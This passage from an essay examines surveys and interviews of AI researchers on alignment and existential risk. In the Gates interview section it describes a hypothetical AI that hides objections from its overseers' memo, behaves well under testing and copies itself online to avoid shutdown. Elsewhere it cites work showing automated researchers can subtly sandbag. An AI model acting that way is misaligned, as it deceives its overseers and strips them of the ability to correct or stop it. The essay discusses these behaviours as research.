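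The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine, MIT Technology Review, with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked his respondents whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had asked about this in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would have bad or extremely bad effects. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

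They also warned about confident predictions. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's conclusion did not follow from his data. A person can fear something they expect to happen in 30 years. Their reply is less convincing as an argument for doing a lot of alignment research in 2016. Early action on climate change has a fairly predictable benefit, because greenhouse gases accumulate and people know how to emit less. In 2016 nobody could say with similar confidence which alignment research would be useful decades later. The story about Rutherford shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong, but experts have also expected technologies within a few years that never came.

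Etzioni's published response was conciliatory. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that scientists should assess claims about risk using data, and left the remaining differences for time to settle. He did not address the comparison with climate change. His position may also have been closer to his critics' than his article suggested. He told Inverse that harmful AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years or more, but neither urgent nor imminent. In the terms of the later survey, he accepted that the problem might be important but put a low value on working on it now.

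### The "too early" argument in 2026

Etzioni's argument depended on a long wait, and recent progress, for example in mathematics, has made that assumption much harder to defend. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Grace and colleagues note that AI still trailed people in competition-level mathematics in April 2024, according to the AI Index, an annual report on the field. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of experts on whether AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems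 that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Even 30% is a substantial chance of a major breakthrough within 15 years.

Some of the warning signs that Etzioni himself proposed have also appeared. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a later essay in which he compared these signs to canaries in a coal mine. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what "it" refers to in an ambiguous sentence. Language models now handle such sentences easily, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities.

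Forecasts have moved in the same direction. AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, under the headline "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which expects an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration of progress as AI takes over AI research) in 2027. That date is unusually early and may well be wrong. Progress on proofs, which a computer can check, may also be a poor guide to progress on tasks where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones. But the "too early" argument still requires confidence that decades are left, and the record of the past few years gives little support for that.

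The other part of the argument, that researchers could not usefully study misaligned systems before such systems existed, has also weakened. A summary of the experts' comments in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes AI's deceptive capabilities as "well demonstrated" and notes that appropriate controls are not in wide use. One expert warned that even misalignment well short of a catastrophe could cost billions if it affected many AI agents. Researchers can now study some of the relevant failures in systems that people use, instead of guessing what those systems will be like. However, an ability to deceive does not establish a settled tendency to do so, and none of this proves that more capable systems will try to take control.

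Someone who wants to postpone the work in 2026 can argue instead that AI will soon do alignment research faster and more cheaply than people can. In the formula above, having many automated researchers would sharply reduce the value of adding one more human. This is a better argument than distance, but it assumes that people will be able to trust the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites work from Anthropic titled "Automated researchers can subtly sandbag", which means that they can deliberately underperform without making it obvious. If an AI's alignment research is itself hard to check, a company could accept a flawed solution and use it to train the next system. The prospect of automation is a good reason to leave some routine experiments for later, but methods for checking an automated researcher's work have to be ready before anyone relies on it.

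## What researchers know and say in conversation

When someone calls Russell's problem "very important", the answer doesn't show whether they have thought about it for years or first read about it a minute earlier, in the excerpt that AI Impacts supplies. One smaller study measured how well researchers knew the main ideas of AI safety. In another, an interviewer presented the arguments to researchers and discussed their replies.

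### How many researchers know the ideas

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people who had at least a year of experience in machine learning or a published paper, and about 10% replied. Most of those invited were NeurIPS authors. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the study.

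Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, starting with the alignment problem. The second, scalable oversight, covers methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. For example, someone who can't follow a very long computer program might have another AI system point out the suspicious parts. The third, instrumental convergence, generalizes Russell's point about shutdown. It holds that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The last and most specialized, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

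| Idea | Know it well or a fair amount | Know a little | Have only heard of it, or never have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 16% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 15% | 77% |

(The middle column is what remains after subtracting the two figures that Field gives.)

With 111 answers, the margin of error on the 47% is about 9 percentage points. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well and another 16% knew a little about it, so more than 21% must have heard of it.

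These ratings also measure vocabulary as much as understanding. Respondents also rated four machine learning concepts, and 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Anyone who trains neural networks does something like this, so many of the 43% surely knew the idea without its textbook name. Similarly, 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. At least 14% must have accepted a version of the idea while hardly recognizing its name.

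Even so, a third of these experts had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. If the respondents to the AI Impacts survey were similar, many of the 86% who called Russell's problem important were giving their first impression of it.

### Does familiarity make people more concerned?

Field also asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements, most of them about AI risk. Some concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table condenses seven of the statements, and its last three columns show average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

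| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
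| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Since 77% and 42% add up to 119%, at least 19% of respondents thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI is too far away to worry about. They may have had other catastrophes in mind. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

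Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool tended to think that it can always be turned off and that the risks are overstated. People who expected AI to develop drives of its own tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group knew less about AI safety. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that badly behaved AIs can always be turned off, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

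Field suggests from this that skepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. That may be partly right, but the evidence is weak. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% is about four people. Only about 23 knew instrumental convergence well, and the 12-point gap between them and everyone else could easily be chance. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

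The safety researchers also complicate the comparison. Every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths, so there were probably seven of them, and an average of 1.29 means that none of the seven agreed that AIs can always be turned off. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, as seems likely, then about four of the other 19 people who knew the idea agreed, or 21%. That is 20 points below the 41%, a gap about as large as its margin of error. Most of the seven came from a fellowship for people who already wanted to work on AI safety, so their concern was probably at least as much a cause of their reading the literature as a result of it. Researchers who find the subject implausible also have little reason to learn its terms.

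Field ran a small experiment, which can separate these explanations better than a correlation can. Participants rated the nine statements, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. One text was Russell's excerpt. Another, used as the comparison, was a WIRED article on preventing malicious uses of AI that did not mention AGI or human extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

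This is the closest thing to a test of whether Russell's excerpt raises agreement in the AI Impacts survey, and it gives no sign of a large effect. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. One short passage may also be too little to change a settled opinion.

### The Gates interviews

Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 researchers by video for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five had been recommended, and were generally more senior researchers whose opinions about safety seemed particularly useful.

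The invitations offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI, without mentioning AI safety. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and that those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to help, talk about their work or earn the money. So although the names were selected randomly, the researchers who replied were not a random sample. The neutral wording should still have reduced the bias toward people already worried about AI.

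Gates began with open questions about what excited and worried the interviewee, then asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do a chief executive's job. Gates then presented the two main arguments, using such a "CEO AI" as the example in both. In the first, people tell the system to maximize profit while avoiding exploitation and side effects, but nobody knows how to express all of that as a precise mathematical objective. Interviewees responded to the claim that highly intelligent systems will not optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

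In the second, the CEO AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. If it needs their approval and they want a one-page memo, it can leave out of the memo whatever might make them object. The claim was that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is dangerous. That claim is close to the third premise of Russell's argument.

Maheen Shermohammed later led an analysis of the transcripts, in which an assistant, with some help from Gates, had tagged the common responses.

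| | Alignment argument | Shutdown argument |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewees with some response | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |
| Must have done both | At least 18 | At least 15 |

The figures of 58% and 60% include everyone who ever called the argument valid, even if they also called it invalid. Counting only people who accepted an argument and never rejected it would give at most 39% and 44%. In June 2022 Gates, the interviewer, told an audience at Stanford that researchers had agreed much less with the shutdown argument than with the alignment argument, yet the final counts are almost identical. Counting these mixed responses as agreement may explain the discrepancy.

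Both shares are far below the 86% who called Russell's problem at least moderately important in 2023. But Gates's interviewees had to accept a stronger claim, that systems *will* fail to do what their designers intended and that this is dangerous, while the 2023 respondents only had to agree that Russell's excerpt described an important problem. ChatGPT may also have made the idea of very capable AI easier to take seriously by 2023.

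About 75% of the researchers said at some stage that humanity would eventually build AGI (which Gates defined only loosely), and 22% thought it would never happen, usually because they couldn't see current progress leading to it. This second group was less likely to accept either argument, which makes sense, since someone who expects AGI never to be built has little reason to worry about its goals. Language models have improved greatly since early 2022, so this reason for rejecting the arguments is probably less common now.

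Of the interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. In Field's later survey, 67% of respondents knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The term has probably spread, but comparing 41% with 67% doesn't show by how much, because Field's sample included people from a safety fellowship.

The interviews also help test whether ignorance explains skepticism. Of the participants who had never heard of AI alignment, thirty, or a little over half, called the argument for it valid after hearing it. Just under two thirds of those who already knew the term did the same, but with groups of this size the difference could be chance. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, describes the link between prior exposure and sympathy for the arguments as weak but fairly robust. Lack of exposure may well explain why some researchers were not concerned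 about alignment before the interview, but over a third of those who had heard of it still did not accept the argument.

Interviewees at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. This is some evidence that the arguments don't appeal mainly to weaker researchers. But the analysis compared many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, and some pairs will look related by chance.

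### What interviewees objected to

The most common objections to the alignment argument were that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that people have alignment problems too, that testing would catch failures, that designers would choose better objectives, and that alignment does not have to be perfect.

It is reasonable to expect normal progress to fix failures that customers notice, because a company whose product ignores instructions will lose business. The CEO AI's memo is a harder case because its readers are satisfied, so the company has no commercial reason to fix anything. Gates also doubted that the companies building the most powerful systems had strong enough incentives to align them fully.

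Testing has a similar weakness. It should catch ordinary errors, but a system that avoids being shut down would have a reason to behave well while people are testing it. So anyone who relies on testing to answer the first argument also needs an answer to the second.

Some interviewees said that people have alignment problems too, and they had a point, because societies cope with selfish and mistaken people all the time. Gates replied that most people have little power compared with what a very advanced AI might have, and that an AI's values could be much stranger than those of humans, who resemble one another in biology and culture. The point about power is the stronger one. Courts, elections and competition restrain people because no individual is much more capable than everyone else combined, and they might fail to restrain an AI that was.

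The claim that perfect alignment is unnecessary is correct when the objective includes everything that matters and only the weights are slightly wrong. Suppose the objective of the village's water system gave crops a weight of 40% and the stream and homes 30% each, when the villagers value all three equally. The system would divide the water 40, 30 and 30, and the villagers would get a value of 33.0 instead of the best possible 33.3. If the objective left out homes altogether, the value would fall to zero. The objection therefore holds only if designers can list everything that matters, and Russell's argument starts from the premise that they can't.

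Interviewees most often responded to the shutdown argument by saying that designers would not give a system an objective that created an incentive to avoid shutdown, or that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Others said that people could physically stop the machine, or simply not tell it that it could be shut down. Gates answered that a system able to reason as well as a person might foresee the attempt to stop it and copy itself to the internet, and that it would discover that it could be shut down just by learning how the world works. The second answer is convincing, but the first assumes that the system has enough access to copy itself, and an interviewee who expects strict controls could reject that assumption. Gates also accepted that no AI system in 2022 behaved this way.

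Some interviewees disputed the importance of the arguments more than the arguments themselves. Seventeen considered deliberate misuse of AI a bigger problem, and eleven thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale threats. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and several people brought up the war, so they may have been thinking about nuclear weapons more than usual.

### The follow-up, and the effect of the interviewer

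In July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees to ask permission to publish their transcripts, and added two yes-or-no questions. Eighty-two replied.

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs? | 42 (51%) |
| Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work? | 12 (15%) |

With a reply rate of 95%, missing answers hardly matter. Even if the four people who did not reply would all have answered "no", the shares answering "yes" would be 49% and 14%. It is harder to know what a "yes" means. Gates notes that it is hard to tell what the new actions or lasting effects were, although some people's comments suggested that the effect on beliefs was meaningful for many of them.

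Researchers could also report a lasting effect without having been persuaded. Of those who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. A skeptic might have come away with new doubts, gained a better understanding of a view they still reject, or been surprised to learn that some colleagues worry about alignment.

Twelve people reported doing something new, and 13 had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research, but nobody was in both groups. Some of the 12 had never answered the question about their interest, and a new action could be as small as mentioning the subject to a colleague. Still, the result is a reason not to predict what researchers will do from the interest they express in conversation.

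Gates was also not a neutral interviewer. In the Stanford talk, Gates argued that AGI was likely within the audience's lifetime and that society was investing too little in making advanced AI safe. Gates often argued back when interviewees raised objections, and steered them away from discussing consciousness. An interviewer like this can affect the answers even while treating everyone fairly. A paid interviewee who has spent an hour with a friendly, well-prepared advocate may concede a point, or later say that the conversation mattered, out of politeness.

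The tagging rule made this worse because a person who objected could face several counterarguments, and conceding just one was enough to count them among those who had called the argument valid. The assistant who did most of the tagging knew the purpose of the study, and Gates made some of the corrections. The choice of questions added another bias. When Gates asked people whether they had changed their minds about anything, 24 of the 58 with a response (41%) said yes, but he tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so. If nobody else had changed their mind, the share among all 97 would be 25%.

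Conversation has advantages that partly make up for this. An interviewer can clear up a misunderstanding before it affects the answer, and some people seem to have been working out their opinions as they talked. Nine of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen also estimated when it would, and a questionnaire would have recorded only one of those answers. The pressure to agree also makes the rejections more informative. Forty of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument never called it valid, despite talking for an hour with someone who believed it, so most of them were probably sincere.

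The lasting effects are harder to interpret because no interviewees had a different conversation for comparison. Field's short texts produced no clear change, whereas half of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting one, but the studies measured change differently. Field compared people's ratings before and after reading, while Gates asked people whether they thought they had been affected. To separate the effect of the arguments from that of the person presenting them, a researcher could randomly assign some interviewees to talk to a skeptic, collect the same ratings before and after, and have someone other than the interviewer send the follow-up email.

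## Whether safety research should have more priority

A researcher can accept most of Russell's argument and still think that society already does enough about the problem he describes. In 2023 AI Impacts asked a random selection of its survey respondents whether safety research should have more priority, and 1,329 people answered.

| How much society should prioritize AI safety research, compared with now | Share of respondents |
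|---|---|
| Much less | 2% |
| Less | 6% |
| About the same | 22% |
| More | 36% |
| Much more | 34% |

Seventy percent of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and 8% wanted it to have less. About half of those who wanted more chose "much more".

Sampling error cannot explain a majority this large, but people who gave the same answer may have wanted different things.

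### What respondents read about safety research

The definition that AI Impacts gave respondents excludes both work aimed mainly at capabilities and any reduction in risk that comes from better capabilities. For example, a better camera system for a self-driving car may prevent many accidents, but an engineer who builds it to improve the car's driving is doing capabilities research. A respondent who expects ordinary progress of this kind to make AI safe enough has good reason to answer "about the same".

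Everyone saw four examples of safety research:

- making machine learning systems easier for people to interpret, if the purpose is safety
- research on long-term existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future
- formal verification of AI systems, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification
- policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI

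The policy example doesn't fit the definition very well. A study of how to bring AI tutors to poor schools would aim to increase a benefit rather than minimize a risk. Someone who wanted more money for such studies but none for technical alignment work could still have answered "more".

Technical safety research is a large field, even without policy work. In *Expert Survey*, a 2025 study of research priorities, 53 experts rated the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical safety and security research. The most promising areas included tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and deception, and better oversight of AI agents. Two people who answered "much more" might therefore disagree about which research to fund.

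In 2023 AI Impacts tested whether changing the list of examples would affect the answers. It showed a randomly chosen half of the respondents a fifth example, on methods to identify, measure and reduce biases in AI models. Bias is a harm that existing systems already cause, and some researchers might care about it much more than about human extinction, so the new example could easily have attracted support.

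The added example made no detectable difference. Grace and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 standard deviations between the two groups' average answers. If the example had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 56% of the time. Each group had roughly 660 people, so a shift of 10 percentage points in support would almost certainly have shown up. The team therefore combined the groups, which also makes it easier to compare the 2023 answers with those of earlier years, when everyone saw only the four original examples.

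Respondents may already have counted work on bias as safety research. They may have answered from a general attitude to "safety" and paid little attention to the list. Or the answers of people who liked the new example may have offset those of people who disliked it. The test cannot separate these explanations. It also does not measure the effect of mentioning existential risk, because both groups saw that example. To test that effect, a survey could show some respondents only the existential risk example and others only the one about bias.

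### More than what?

AI Impacts did not tell respondents how much priority safety research currently has, so each answer depends on how much the respondent thinks it has as well as how much they want it to have. The table below shows three imaginary respondents, who all think of priority as a share of AI research.

| Respondent | Share they believe goes to safety | Share they want | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
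| Ana | 1% | 3% | Much more |
| Ben | 5% | 5% | About the same |
| Chloe | 15% | 10% | Less |

Chloe wants more than three times as much safety research as Ana, but the survey would record Ana as a strong supporter and Chloe as an opponent. At most one of the three can be right about the current share, and even an expert might struggle to tell which, because the share depends on what counts as safety research.

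Respondents' mistakes about the current effort need not cancel out. If most underestimate it, some of the 70% might be satisfied once they learned the true figure. If most overestimate it, the 70% is too low. A survey could avoid the problem by asking what share of research, staff or money should go to safety. The existing answers show that most respondents wanted more than they thought society was doing, but not how much they would consider enough.

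### The 2019 survey

An earlier survey used a different definition and got almost the same result. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019. Most of them had published papers at the 2018 NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and the rest had taken part in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. The team offered a one-in-ten chance of a $250 gift card, and 524 people (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

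Of the 284 people asked about priority, 38% answered "more" and 30% "much more", which gives the published figure of 68% (margin of error about 5 points). Another 24% answered "about the same", 5% wanted less or much less, and 3% did not know. AI Impacts did not offer "I don't know" as an answer, so the comparison is fairer without the eight people who did not know. Support in 2019 is then 70%, the same as in 2023.

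| | AI Impacts, 2023 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of safety research | Minimizing the risks of AI systems | Making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what the operator intends |
| Work done mainly to improve capabilities | Explicitly excluded | Not mentioned |
| Technical examples | Interpretability, formal verification and, for half of respondents, reducing bias | Interpretability, coping with unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, and following the operator's true intentions |
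| Other examples | Existential risk, policy research | None |
| Who should give it priority | Society | "For instance, the tech industry, the academic field, and governments" |

The 2019 definition is broader than the 2016 one because it covers a lot of ordinary engineering. A company that makes its chatbot better at following instructions is making it behave as the operator intends, so the work counts even if the company cares only about sales. The definition is also narrower because it leaves out policy research, and its examples don't mention existential risk. Zhang and colleagues wrote it after consulting safety researchers, and they warn that the change may explain why support was higher than in 2016.

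The broader wording may also explain why so many people said they were familiar with safety research. On a scale from 0 to 4, 15% chose 4, which the survey described as "very familiar", for instance from having worked on the subject. Only 3% chose 0. Under the broader wording, anyone who had tried to make an image classifier work on blurry photographs could reasonably claim some experience of safety research.

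The answers are surprisingly similar given how different the definitions are. Researchers may want more of nearly everything that either team called safety research. Or many of them may respond to the word "safety" and hardly use the definition, which would also fit the result of the bias test. In that case, the 70% would measure goodwill toward the field and be a poor guide to which research anyone wants. The two surveys cannot show which explanation is right, because they are four years apart. If researchers became more concerned in that time, the 2019 wording must have drawn more support than the AI Impacts wording would have drawn in 2019.

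The surveys are also not fully independent. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe worked on both the 2016 AI Impacts survey and the 2019 survey, and Open Philanthropy helped fund both. The agreement between the surveys is stronger evidence that the result doesn't depend on exact wording than that a team of skeptics would get the same result.

Zhang and colleagues named examples of who should prioritize safety research, which makes their question clearer than one about "society". Researchers do not trust all of these institutions equally. Asked how much they trusted various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, on a scale from 0 to 3, they gave scientific associations such as AAAI an average of 2.12. Technology companies averaged 0.98 and the US government 0.94, both slightly below "not too much trust". Someone who answered "more" might therefore welcome a university program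 but be suspicious of a government laboratory or a company's own safety team, and a single question about priority would not show this.

### What people might give up

Neither survey mentioned a cost or another use for the money. The answers therefore show whether respondents want safety research to have more or less priority, but not how much funding they would shift if it had to come from other work, such as medical imaging.

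People tend to support many issues when they don't have to choose between them. Zhang and colleagues listed 13 issues and asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage them carefully over the next ten years. Respondents each rated five of the issues on a scale from 0 to 3. Twelve of the 13 averaged more than 2, or "somewhat important". Ensuring that AI systems are safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values ranked tenth, with 2.35. Bias in criminal justice came first with 2.59, followed by the safety of self-driving cars and the prevention of critical failures, such as a power cut lasting several days.

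These differences are small, and two of the top three issues are safety problems. Researchers may find it easier to give a high rating to a specific danger than to a general aim. Still, a person who says that safety research should have more priority may want the same for many other causes, and would not necessarily rank alignment near the top.

One possible drawback of safety research is slower AI progress. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 675 respondents which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. The 65% who did not choose a slower rate can be compared with the 70% who wanted safety research to have more priority. If the random assignment worked as intended, at least 35% of respondents held both views.

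Someone could consistently want rapid progress because they expect AI to cure diseases, and want safety research to keep that progress from ending in disaster. But if the extra safety work required developers to delay new systems, respondents who want both would have to decide which they cared about more. The 70% therefore can't all be counted as supporters of a slowdown.

Another question in the 2019 survey did ask respondents to consider drawbacks, including the time required of researchers. Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should practice "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm. The lead and senior authors would discuss the ethical implications for at least an hour, and the discussion could end in a decision not to publish some of the research. In response, 59% agreed and about a third disagreed, compared with the 5% who had wanted less priority for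 safety research.

The effect on researchers' own work probably explains only part of that difference. The question about review had no neutral answer, so people with no strong opinion had to take a side or say that they didn't know. Some researchers also object on principle to withholding results. Even so, many more people resisted a safety measure that would affect their own work than resisted giving safety research more priority in general, though a majority accepted the measure.

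### A choice between safety and general AI

A survey by the AI association AAAI came closer to comparing safety research with a specific alternative. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, chaired a panel of 24 researchers who studied the direction of the field from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The panel also surveyed the association's community and received 475 responses, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). AAAI (2025) reports that about 20% of respondents were students, and that 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research.

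In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which 77% of respondents, when they had to choose, gave priority to designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% to the direct pursuit of AGI.

This result is stronger evidence than the answers to the priority question in one way, because respondents who chose an acceptable balance of risk and benefit had to rank it above AGI, which several of the largest AI companies openly pursue. However, it does not show that they want safety research to have more priority. A developer can improve the balance by making a system more useful without making it safer. A researcher who builds software to detect tumors could choose this option because they want practical tools and have no interest in general AI.

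Respondents may also have rejected the direct pursuit of AGI because they did not expect it to work. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% gave both answers. Some of them might change their minds about pursuing AGI if they came to think it was achievable, and AI has improved a great deal since they answered. Others might become more cautious, because AGI is more dangerous if it can be built.

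O'Donovan and colleagues prefer surveys like AAAI's, in which researchers reflect on their own field, to the forecasts in the AI Impacts survey. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future and conceals how uncertain and divided they are. This is a reasonable objection to the questions on extinction, but the priority question does not require a forecast. Its weakness is that respondents do not have to make a trade-off, which a future survey could correct by having them divide a fixed budget between safety research and other AI work.

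### Could keen respondents explain the majority?

Grace put a rough upper limit of 10.3% on the share of 2023 respondents who were AI safety specialists. That was the share who said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer AI Impacts explained to respondents as "a particular interest of mine".

Suppose that every one of these people wanted more priority for safety research, and remove them all from the sample. Out of 100 respondents, 89.7 remain, and 70 − 10.3 = 59.7 of them want more. Support is then

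59.7 / 89.7 = 66.6%,

or about 67%. The true effect is likely to be smaller, because some of the people with a particular interest must have given other answers, and a fair sample would still include a few of them. So even if keen respondents were greatly overrepresented, they could not have created the majority by themselves.

The calculation deals only with people who called the subject a particular interest. Others may have been keen enough to take part without going that far. The next answer down was "a lot", for people who had thought enough to have their own views. According to an appendix by Grace and colleagues, 1,113 respondents chose one of these two answers, or about 42% of those who finished the survey. Removing all of them, and assuming again that every one had wanted more, would reduce support to 48%. (The count may be wrong. Other figures in the same table imply that hardly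 anyone who had thought "a moderate amount" about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes a 10% chance, which is difficult to believe.)

That second calculation is far too pessimistic, since it assumes that more than a thousand people all agreed. The 2019 survey better shows how closely interest and support are related. Zhang and colleagues scored the answers on priority from −2 for "much less" to 2 for "much more", with 1 for "more". On average, each extra point of familiarity with safety research went with only 0.1 points more support. The predicted score was 0.7 for someone who had never heard of the subject and 1.1 for someone who knew it very well. Familiarity explained about 1.5% of the variation in the answers. If the pattern was similar in 2023, removing the most interested respondents would hardly change the result.

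None of this covers the 85% of invited researchers who did not reply in 2023. Some of them disliked the survey or its organizers, and no adjustment to the respondents' answers can show what they would have said. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions, though it thinks the real share is lower. If the poll is right, these people make up 8.5 of every 100 invited. If none of them wanted more priority for safety research but 67% of the other 91.5 did, overall support would be about 61%.

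Even this is probably too low. Dietterich and van Erven objected to the survey's emphasis on extinction, not to research on the harms of AI. A critic who is tired of hearing about superintelligence may strongly support work on discrimination or fraud, and such work fits the survey's definition of safety research if it mainly aims to reduce those risks.

Differences in who replies can also make support look lower than it is. Women's share of the 2023 respondents was only 66% of their share of non-respondents, and in 2019 men rated the priority of safety research almost half a point lower than other respondents did. Better representation of women would probably raise support only slightly, since they make up about one in ten of the researchers invited. Industry researchers were also underrepresented in 2023, but in 2019 their answers were very close to those of academics.

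Support among everyone invited in 2023 would be below half only if fewer than about 46% of the people who did not reply wanted more priority for safety research. That share would be at least 24 percentage points lower than among those who did reply. A gap that large is possible, but it would require a much stronger link between opinion and participation than anyone has found so far.

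## How support has changed since 2016

In 2016, when AI Impacts first asked the priority question, slightly under half of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority. About two thirds did in 2022, and 70% did in 2023. Ratings of Russell's problem also rose after 2016, although the share of respondents choosing the most emphatic answer seems to have fallen somewhat since.

Grace and colleagues chart the earlier answers to the Russell questions and describe them in words, so some entries in the table below are not percentages. The 5% and 20% in the second row come from a forum summary of the surveys.

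| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research should have more or much more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Russell's problem is among the most important in the field | 5% | 20% | 13% |
| It is very important, or among the most important | Lower ratings than in 2022 | More than half | 54% |
| It is harder or much harder than other problems in AI | Lower ratings than in 2022 | More than half | 57% |
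| Work on it today is more or much more valuable than other work | Lower ratings than in 2022 | Not the general view | 31% |

The forum figures are consistent with Grace and colleagues, who write that respondents in 2022 rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than those in 2016. If the 20% figure is right, the share choosing the top answer fell by 7 percentage points from 2022 to 2023. Assuming that about 263 people answered this question in 2022, the same number as answered the priority question, the 95% interval for the fall is roughly 2 to 12 points, so the fall was probably not due to chance alone.

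The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, also fell, from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. So the most intense concern seems to have eased, while a broad majority still supported safety research.

The second-highest importance answer may have been labeled "important" in 2016 instead of "very important". If so, the share choosing the top two answers has risen more than it appears. The top answer has had the same label in every round, so a wording change would affect it less.

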